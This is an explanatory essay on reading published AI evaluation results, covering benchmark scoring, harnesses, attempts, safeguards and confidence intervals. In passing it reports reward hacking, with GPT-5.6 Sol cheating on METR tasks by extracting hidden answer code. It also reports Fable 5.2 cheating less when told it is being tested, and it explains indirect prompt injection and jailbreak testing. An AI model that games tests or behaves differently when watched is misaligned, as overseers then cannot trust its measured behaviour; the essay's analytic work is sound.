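# What can be validly inferred from published aggregate AI evaluation results

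## What developers publish and what readers conclude from it

In an AI evaluation, researchers give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, sometimes to find out what it can do and sometimes to look for bad behaviour, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The companies that build AI models run many evaluations before a release and publish the results, nearly always as aggregates. An aggregate result is one number or verdict that summarises many test items or runs, such as "89.6% of known vulnerabilities found" or "very low risk". The companies mostly keep the item-level results, the outcomes of each separate question or run, private.

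People other than a model's developers have to reason from the published summaries. A hospital choosing a model and a civil servant worried about one see the same few percentages, and both need to know how much they can justifiably conclude from them.

### Where the results appear

The launch announcement reaches the most people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) first describes what the models achieved (solving two open problems in black-hole physics and formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours) and then turns to performance. The main feature of such a page is usually a table of benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring, so that different models can be given the same test. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on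 FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The table also includes a result where Fable 5.2 scored lower than a competitor, with 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, against 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These are first-party results, which means that the model's own developer reports them. The technology blog TecAdmin, in *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), sensibly tells its readers to treat vendors' figures as claims.

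When a developer releases a model, it reports the tests in a system card, which some companies call a model card or model report. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. The number of quantitative tests reported ranges from a handful to dozens, depending on the company. Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the model's HealthBench scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original test, so any HealthBench scores copied before the revision are wrong.

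Companies also keep standing safety pages that cover several models. OpenAI describes its evaluations hub as a "snapshot" of a "subset" of its safety evaluations and refers readers to the system cards for the rest. Anthropic's Transparency Hub has a summary table for each model. In the table for Claude Opus 4.7, the row for benchmark results contains no scores, only a pointer to section 8 of the system card.

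Leaderboards rank models and are a source of third-party results, meaning results reported by anyone other than the developer. The best-known example in 2026 is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into a single score. Fable 5.2 took first place with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. It displaced Gemini 4 Carbon, whose narrow win over Claude Opus 5.5 had been reported only days earlier in Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

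### A score, a rate and a verdict

Most of what a system card contains falls into one of three types, and it helps to see a real line of each.

A capability score measures how well the model does something. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the score on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions that involve images, is 70.6%. (Anthropic first printed 70.7% and corrected it on 10 February.)

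A safety rate measures how often a model behaves acceptably or unacceptably. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted indirect prompt injection 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's.

A threshold verdict says whether a model has reached a defined level of capability, without giving a number. OpenAI states in the same card that Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own scheme of danger levels. Critical means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

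The opposite verdict, a rule-out claim that test results show a model lacks a given dangerous capability, is more common and harder to check. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the second of its biology thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside can tell what higher number would have reversed it. For example, the evidence includes expert teams' reports, none of which scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, but readers can't tell whether a 5 would have been enough. A verdict can also stay the same while the underlying risk changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 puts the model's alignment risk, roughly the risk that it acts against its developers' intentions, at "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". A reader who sees only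 the label won't learn that the risk has risen.

### How an aggregate is made

Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test is a good example because the number of items is public. Anthropic had its models look for 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

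The choice of test items can change a score substantially even if the model stays the same. Because OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from conversations that its existing models were handling badly, error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic, as the company itself warns.

Next the developer runs the model on the items, once or several times each. The score depends partly on the harness, which is the software that presents the tasks to the model, gives it tools and manages its memory during the test. It also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. In a 2024 example from the safety researcher Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a general-knowledge benchmark when prompted to reason step by step, and 87.2% when tested in the same way as the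 models OpenAI compared it with. OpenAI highlighted the higher score and disclosed its method in the caption, but not every launch page gives such settings.

Developers then grade the responses. For a multiple-choice question, a program compares the model's letter with the correct one. For open-ended behaviour, the grader is often another AI model, and the result depends partly on the scale it uses. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of how it gets one such figure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape what it did. Anthropic publishes the share of transcripts rated 6 or higher, so a transcript rated 5 counts the same as one rated 1. For Mythos 5.2, the share was 43%.

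Evaluation results can be averaged in more than one way. The simplest average counts every item once. For one of its jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to talk the model out of its refusals, OpenAI allows the attacker n attempts and credits the model only if it withstands all of them, so the same model scores lower as n grows. Some percentages aren't shares of items. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of such documents, labels the measure "human-relative efficiency", so the figure isn't the share of games the model won.

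Last, the developer rounds the score. If Mythos 5.2 had one attempt at each vulnerability, 89.6% means that it found either 1,638 or 1,639 of them, since both counts round to the same figure. Those two counts are bounds, the lowest and highest values of an unknown quantity that are consistent with what the developer published. These bounds are very tight, but the bounds on other quantities, such as how many of the hardest hundred vulnerabilities Mythos found, are too wide to be useful.

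The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value that unlimited testing of the same kind would give. For a share p of n independent items, the usual formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives about 0.7 percentage points for Mythos's score of 89.6% on 1,829 items. Mythos leads Opus by 8.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A headline could correctly report this gap in several ways: Mythos found 8.3 percentage points more of the vulnerabilities, found 10.2% more vulnerabilities, or missed 44% fewer.

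The same data can also support opposite conclusions about whether an effect is significant, depending on how the results are combined. Chan describes how OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon. The company split the task into five stages, treated each as an independent test, and used a stricter threshold for statistical significance to correct for running five tests. It reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages belong to one task, and that the combined improvement was significant for people who already had some expertise.

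### Why not publish everything?

Developers publish aggregate scores instead of individual results partly for brevity. Hardly anyone would read 1,829 separate outcomes, and some of the cards are already as long as books. Test items also need to stay secret, because published questions can end up in the next model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization. Some of the material is dangerous to publish, such as a transcript containing a working exploit written by the model.

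Developers also have a financial incentive to report selectively, that is, to publish some results and withhold others depending on what the results show. A launch page is an advertisement as well as a report, and Fable 5.2 came out shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market debut. Selective reporting does not require any false numbers.

Outsiders are in the same position whether a developer withholds item-level results for good reasons or bad ones. With those results, they could do a reanalysis, which is a new analysis of existing results. Without them, they may need a rerun, in which someone other than the original tester tests the model again. A rerun requires access to the model, money and often the secret test items.

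### From a score to a risk

People rarely care about a score for its own sake. They want to know whether the model is dangerous, or any good, and they get there by way of four claims:

1. The model got this score on these items.
2. It performs about this well on tasks of this kind.
3. It has this ability, or this tendency, in real use.
4. The risk is at this level.

Ability means what a model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it, and tendency means what it does in ordinary use. Each step down the list requires an assumption that the score does not establish. Interpreting Astra's 99.79% on indirect prompt injection, for example, soon requires several such assumptions.

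The 99.79% score is an average over queries to the model under attack, and GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, generated the attacks. To accept it as the score on these items, a reader has to assume that OpenAI set the test up properly and that the grader recognised successful attacks. Small grading errors matter when the reported failure rate is only 0.21%. If the grader missed one successful attack in every 500 queries, it missed about half of the failures. Still, both assumptions seem reasonable, and the drop in failures from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18, is striking.

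Generalizing to all prompt injections requires that GPT-Red's attacks resemble the ones other people would write. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach in training to make the model resistant, so some of the eighteenfold improvement could come from Astra having learned patterns particular to this attacker. OpenAI addresses this problem elsewhere in the card, where half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from an attacker kept out of the training data. It also had Astra tested against prompt injections from Gray Swan, an outside company. Evidence of that kind can support a conclusion about prompt injections in general, but the 99.79% can't support one alone.

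The 0.21% average is also hard to apply to real use, because a real attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance, an attacker with 330 attempts would have about even odds of getting through at least once (0.9979 to the power of 330 is about 0.5). Real attempts are not independent, and the same average would also fit a case where one attack in 476 works every time and the rest never work, so anyone who found the working attack could succeed with it repeatedly. However, a product may have extra defences around the model that catch what the model misses.

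A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a different company's model, and peralice calls it very tentative. It does not show that Astra resists injections only when it suspects a test. But somebody has to check the assumption that a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects one, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results tell us much outside the settings of the test.

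Even if all of that went well and 0.21% were the failure rate in daily use, the risk would still depend on how often attacks arrive and what the model can do once an attacker controls it. An email assistant that received a million malicious messages a month would obey 2,100 of them. That would be a nuisance if the assistant could only draft replies for a person to approve, but a catastrophe for many people if it could send money. The published percentage would be 99.79% in both cases.

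## Finding out what a published score measured

A published score describes one model doing certain tasks under certain conditions, and changing any of these can move the score by tens of points. A reader who wants to know what a percentage measured needs to find out seven things:

1. the exact version of the model
2. the version of the benchmark, and which of its tasks the tester used
3. the scoring rule
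4. the harness and tools
5. the number of attempts
6. the computing budget
7. whether the safeguards were on or off

Developers rarely explain in one place what a published score measured. Most of what they disclose is in the footnotes under a launch table, in the table's row labels, or deep in the system card. The rest is sometimes in the benchmark's paper or leaderboard.

### Which model, on which tasks

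One name often covers several models. OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in its launch table, and notes underneath that "GPT-5.6 Sol" means the version in its API and coding tools, which differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT chats. The ExploitGym scores in the columns for Anthropic's Claude Fable are from Claude Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards.

Scores published under the same model name can be very different. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which reports a large audit of published results, found that one organisation gave Meta's Llama 3.2 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while another gave it 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may well have tested different models. The safest label is the dated name that developers use in their APIs, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, because it identifies a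 single snapshot.

Benchmarks have versions too, since their developers add tasks and repair faulty ones. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an AI agent can do long jobs on a desktop computer, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts scattered across several applications. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced the benchmark with 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each, and reported results on a release dated 24 June. OpenAI tested Astra on the 8 August release, using only the tasks that work without internet access. There are 82 of these, according to *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents that used the same subset, so each task accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the score. One task in the *RSIAgent* experiments failed during setup and the researchers counted it as zero, which is reasonable but could lower a model's score by more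 than a point.

The change of tasks may not matter much in this case. Steel, which compiles results from many sources, lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.6% in Anthropic's report and 70.2% on the offline subset. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two figures are 62.6% and 65.7%. The highest score in Steel's list is 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI left that score out of its table.

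### What counts as success

OSWorld 2.0 has two scoring rules, and they give very different numbers for the same runs. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent gets a task score sᵢ between 0 and 1 according to how many it satisfies. For N tasks, the two results are:

- partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N
- binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that satisfies 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero.

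Claude Opus 4.8, the best model XLANG Lab and collaborators tested, fully completed 20.6% of tasks. Three months later OpenAI announced 72.6% for Astra, but that score includes partial credit. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, so the improvement on the same scoring rule is about 18 points, and even that compares two releases and two sets of tasks. Comparing 72.6% with 20.6% would make AI agents seem to have become three and a half times as good at office work.

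OpenAI's launch page doesn't give a binary score for Astra. The systems that have both, in Steel's list and in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), Alibaba's report on its own computer-use models, suggest a rough range:

| System | Partial score | Binary score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (modified tasks and grading) | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (tested by Snorkel AI) | 68.3% | 31.4% |
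| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (tested by Snorkel AI) | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 53.3% | 21.2% |

Going by these, Astra probably finished about 30 to 40% of its tasks. That is only a guess, because a system with a higher partial-credit score doesn't always finish more tasks. For example, Sai is six points ahead of Muse Spark on partial credit but almost four points behind it on finished tasks.

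XLANG Lab and collaborators added partial credit because a binary score treats an agent that did nothing the same as one that missed a final check. The partial score is therefore better for tracking progress. The binary score is the relevant one for somebody who wants to hand over the expenses claim without checking it, because a claim with the wrong amount still has to be corrected even if it scores 96%. Epoch AI, a research institute, charts the benchmark's binary score, while Steel ranks systems by the partial one. The answer format is also part of the scoring rule, so a virology test that switches from one correct option to several has become a different test.

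A scoring rule also has to specify how to score a run in which the model cheats. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, faced this question when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) at which a model succeeds half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

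METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR counts cheating as success, the estimate rises to over 270 hours. If it discards cheating attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

The 71-hour figure is a poor compromise because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which determine whether a long horizon is real. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more. It's better to think of 11.3 and 270 hours as the two extremes, because if Sol had been unable to cheat, it would presumably have solved some of the tasks it cheated on and failed others.

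METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores and the general trend. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the problem comes from the tester's setup.

### The harness

On the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the benchmark's puzzle games, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had tested the same model on the same games with two different harnesses.

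With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the earlier conversation when it gets too long, which is called compaction.

OpenAI had already worked out why this matters so much, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games went from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth of the output tokens (the chunks of text a model produces). (These scores measure efficiency,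 and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.)

The two headline scores for Astra also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the "high" setting, it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Effort hardly mattered with the adapter, since Astra scored 96.7% even at "none". The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

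Much of the public discussion compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI printed the two scores in the same row of its launch table, with a footnote about Astra's harness. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, in The Next Web, pointed this out and admitted that the outlet had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so the original comparison exaggerated an improvement that is still very large.

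ARC Prize argues that the two scores measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, which makes models comparable, and the adapter tests how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends the second kind of test because it matches how people use the product. OpenAI has a point, because an identical interface isn't automatically a fair one. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't built for. But if every developer brings its own harness, a reader can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from better software around it. The adapter score is therefore more useful for choosing a product to use as sold, and the Standard score is more useful for comparing models across companies.

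Smaller differences in tools have smaller effects. On OSWorld 2.0, letting Opus 4.8 make several tool calls in one step raised its partial score from 49.3% to 54.8%. XLANG Lab and collaborators list the two conditions separately, but a launch table usually shows only one.

### Attempts, budget and safeguards

A model scores higher if it gets several attempts at each task and any success counts. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four.

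A reader can't convert a one-attempt score into a four-attempt score. If each of Sol's attempts had the same independent 55.9% chance of success, it would have solved about 96% of the tasks within four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴ ≈ 0.96). It solved only 68.7% because it kept failing the same tasks.

Developers also summarise repeated runs differently. According to Steel, Google reported the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon on OSWorld 2.0, and Anthropic reported the average of five runs for Opus 5. OpenAI says the scores in its launch table are the highest achieved at any reasoning effort. This information is usually in a single line under the table.

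The computing budget can be a limit on steps, time, tokens or money, and it can reverse a ranking or create a lead between agents that would otherwise score about the same. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 with only 150 steps per task. With 500 steps and the same tool settings, they scored 49.5% and 49.1%. GPT-5.5's lead nearly disappeared because it had mostly finished what it could do by step 150 and Opus had not. The extra steps also raised the cost of the Opus run, from about $1,030 according to *Computer Use*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, to about $3,870 according to Steel.

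OpenAI discloses a similar case in a footnote. On a test of exploiting recent browser vulnerabilities, it lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, a sevenfold lead. OpenAI says Sol's score is an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about 3.4 times that figure.

Safeguards can raise or lower a score, depending on what the test measures. Switching them off raises scores on dangerous tasks because the model stops refusing. OpenAI ran Astra without production safeguards when it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The version OpenAI sells refuses to write such attacks. The 100% is therefore evidence of what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past its safeguards, but little evidence of what an ordinary customer can do.

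If a model is tested with its safeguards on, its refusals can be mistaken for inability. OpenAI left Claude Fable out of three of its biology and chemistry comparisons because the model refuses most of the questions. That was the right decision, since a score of 10% would have looked like a lack of knowledge.

On tests of bad behaviour, extra safeguards lower the failure rate. In OpenAI's internal test of safe computer use, Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of cases and Astra in 2.4%. With AutoReview, a separate check on the agent's actions, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%. Sol's rate was therefore about nine times Astra's without AutoReview and a little over twice Astra's with it. Someone who uses both models with AutoReview should expect the smaller difference.

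### How often the settings are missing

These checks require the settings, which usually aren't public. Reuel and colleagues measured the extent of this problem. They combined evaluation results from a community repository with benchmark descriptions and model catalogues, then merged different names for the same thing. By 4 June 2026 they had 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

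For each combination, they looked for a few settings that anyone would need to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these were just the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of the combinations. The evaluation plan and the limits were missing for every agent test.

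Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and a third party had reported results. On average, the third parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained 0.0%.

That zero means only that the settings weren't in the database, which relies partly on software that converts results and scrapes leaderboards. If a developer put the temperature in an appendix and the software collected only the score, the setting would count as missing. Developers do publish some test conditions, as OpenAI does in its footnotes. It's safer to conclude that developers' settings are hard to find than that developers never disclose them.

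The audit also shows that readers can rarely check one report against another. Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. For the rest, Reuel and colleagues flagged a disagreement when two parties' scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range (five points on a 0 to 100 scale). They report that the parties disagreed in 7.2% of cases by one count and 51.9% by another.

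The two figures have different denominators. The 1.8% comes to about 900 pairs, and 7.2% of those is about 65. The 51.9% is 94 out of 181 groups, each made up of scores from several organisations on the same metric. Most of the 900 pairs apparently contain no such group. Two organisations may have tested a model on the same benchmark but reported different subsets or metrics, in which case their scores can't be compared and no disagreement is counted. The 51.9% is therefore the better figure for judging how often a second organisation gets a similar score, though 181 groups are a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

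The fixed threshold also ignores sampling error. On a maths competition with 30 questions, each question is worth 3.3 points, so getting two more right by luck is enough to trigger a flag. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a three-point gap would almost certainly be real but would go unflagged. Matching names is also error-prone. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 by hand, they found that their software had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks, so some of the 94 disagreements could be comparisons between two different tests. These problems cast little doubt on the 96.5%, which would have to be very wrong to change the overall conclusion.

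### Tracing one score

Part of the confusion comes from writing a result as a model, a benchmark and a number. Reuel and colleagues propose a path with five levels instead. Their example is the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known collection of mathematics problems. The full path is:

- family: MATH, the group of related tests
- composite: Artificial Analysis, the collection in which this result appeared
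- benchmark: MATH-500, the specific test
- split: advanced maths, the part of the test
- metric: accuracy, the share of correct answers

Someone who has only "0.994 on MATH" might compare it with a score on the whole MATH collection, or on its geometry problems. The path rules that out by identifying the test and the metric. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9%, and the 98.9% is also from Artificial Analysis. To find out why these scores differ, a reader still needs the model version, harness and budget.

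### When two scores can be compared

Two published scores can be compared if they come from the same tasks and scoring rule, and if any other difference in conditions is either part of what the reader wants to compare or too small to explain the gap. Astra's 72.6% and Sol's 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 can be compared because OpenAI tested both models on the same subset and gave partial credit to both. OpenAI also reports that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75, so a larger time budget doesn't explain Astra's lead. Astra's 72.6% can't be compared with Opus 4.8's 20.6% because the two results were scored under different rules.

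If two scores can't be compared directly, each is still evidence of what one model did under its own conditions. Astra got 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, whatever Sol would have got. Sometimes the scores can still be compared by checking which model the differences in conditions favoured. Sol's best published score on ARC-AGI-3 is 38.3%, with its reasoning kept and on the public games. Those games seem to be easier for Sol, which got 13.3% on them with the official harness, against 7.8% in the official result. Astra got 62.7% with the Standard harness on ARC Prize's Semi-Private games. Both differences helped Sol and it was still 24 points behind, so Astra is better at these games.

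The same reasoning doesn't work for comparing Fable 5.1's 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 with Astra's 72.6%. Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading, so the five-point lead isn't evidence that Fable is the better model unless a reader knows whether those changes made the test easier or harder, and by how much.

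## Calculating what a published average leaves open

Even when two scores come from the same tasks and the same scoring rule, the gap between them may be due to chance, and a good average may hide a category in which the model fails half the time. A reader who knows a percentage and the number of items behind it can use simple arithmetic to calculate limits on how large either problem could be.

### From a percentage to a standard error

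The formula from the Mythos 5.2 example, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives the standard error (SE) of a score p on n independent items. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If someone repeated the whole test many times with new items, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For a score of 80%:

| Items | Standard error | 95% interval |
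|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 72% to 88% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 79.2% to 80.8% |

The "true value" of a benchmark score depends on which questions the reader cares about. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an infinite supply of similar ones, and defines the true value as the model's average over the whole supply. A reader who cares only about the 1,829 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test can ignore the uncertainty from sampling, but most readers care about vulnerabilities in general. In practice, people write benchmark questions or collect whatever is easy to grade, rather than drawing them at random, so the standard error is better understood as the least uncertainty a reader should have.

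Miller gives a fictional example in which two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, take three tests. Dreadnought wins two by about three points each, and Galleon wins the third by 2.5. Only Galleon's win is statistically significant, although Dreadnought looks like the better model from the scores alone. Galleon's win came on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, while one of Dreadnought's came on a coding test with 164.

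Many benchmarks have too few questions to detect the differences that people read into their results. Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 questions to detect a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time. The arithmetic seems to contain a slip, since the stated assumptions give about 730. But those assumptions also include that luck plays no part in a model's score on a given question. If each model answers every question once, and the questions range evenly from hopeless to trivial, the test needs about 3,600 questions. Under similar conditions, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more.

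### When the formula gives too small an error

The formula treats every item as a separate piece of evidence. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that can't solve a problem in German will often fail it in French too. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for how far the scores within each group rise and fall together. Anthropic's models gave these results:

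| Test | Simple error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (9,622 questions in 588 groups) | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (2,500 questions in 250 groups) | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (3,498 questions in 1,045 groups) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP has many questions about each passage of text. Its standard error is about three times as large as it would be if the questions were independent, so its 9,622 questions give only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones.

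An outsider needs item-level results to calculate a clustered standard error, but can find its upper limit without them. If the items come in groups of m and the model gets each group either all right or all wrong, the clustered standard error is √m times the simple one. MGSM's items come in groups of 10, so its clustered standard error lies between the simple error of 0.86 points and about 2.7 points. Miller's figure of 1.62 is near the middle of this range.

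Repeated runs cause a similar problem. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra three times on each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through typed commands, and reported a score of 59.1%. Treating the 198 runs as independent gives a standard error of 3.5 points. But if Astra always solves the same tasks and always fails the others, the second and third runs add no information, and the standard error is 6.1 points. The published average doesn't show where the standard error falls between these two figures.

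Astra's 7.1-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on this test is therefore weak evidence. If the two scores are independent, the lead is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, even with the smaller standard errors. Astra's 19.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 2.2 times the standard error of that difference, even with the larger standard errors.

Repeating runs is still worthwhile, because much of the noise comes from models giving different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH-500, the error from varying answers was typically more than twice as large as the error from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question removes most of the noise from varying answers.

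*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation reports are 40 to 60% too small, which means the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. A reader who doesn't know how the items are related can therefore reasonably double the simple standard error.

The formula also fails when a test has few questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96.) They had set the model's true success rate themselves, so they could count how often each interval contained it. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap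 intervals, which testers compute by randomly resampling their own results, also failed.

They call this "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for tests with 100 questions. The simulated success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the formula is least accurate near those extremes. It is nearly right for a model that scores 60% on 100 questions, but useless for one that scores 100% on 20 questions, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the interval has no width.

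Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every success rate is equally likely and updates it on the results. The other is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a model that gets 18 of 20 questions right, the simple formula gives an interval of 77% to 103%, but a score can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval is 70% to 97%. Both replacements for the simple formula need only the score and the number of items, so a reader can use them on a published average. Neither corrects for related items. When items were related, Bowyer and colleagues got the right coverage only from a Bayesian model that included the groups.

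### Error bars without labels

If a chart already has error bars, the reader has to find out what they represent. Arawjo, who studies AI evaluation at the Université de Montréal, complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that developers usually draw one standard error on each side of the score. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time. METR's time-horizon chart has labelled 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same data. Scale AI's leaderboard labels its ± figure only as a "range". Epoch AI describes its bars as a confidence interval of plus and minus one standard error, which is accurate but easy to mistake for a 95% interval.

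Anthropic labelled one set of bars "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". If this means Anthropic resampled the runs for each problem but kept the problems fixed, the bars don't include the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

A reader who knows the number of items can often work out whether an error bar shows one standard error or a 95% interval. A score of 80% on 400 items has a simple standard error of two points, so "80 ± 2" is probably one standard error and "80 ± 4" is probably a 95% interval.
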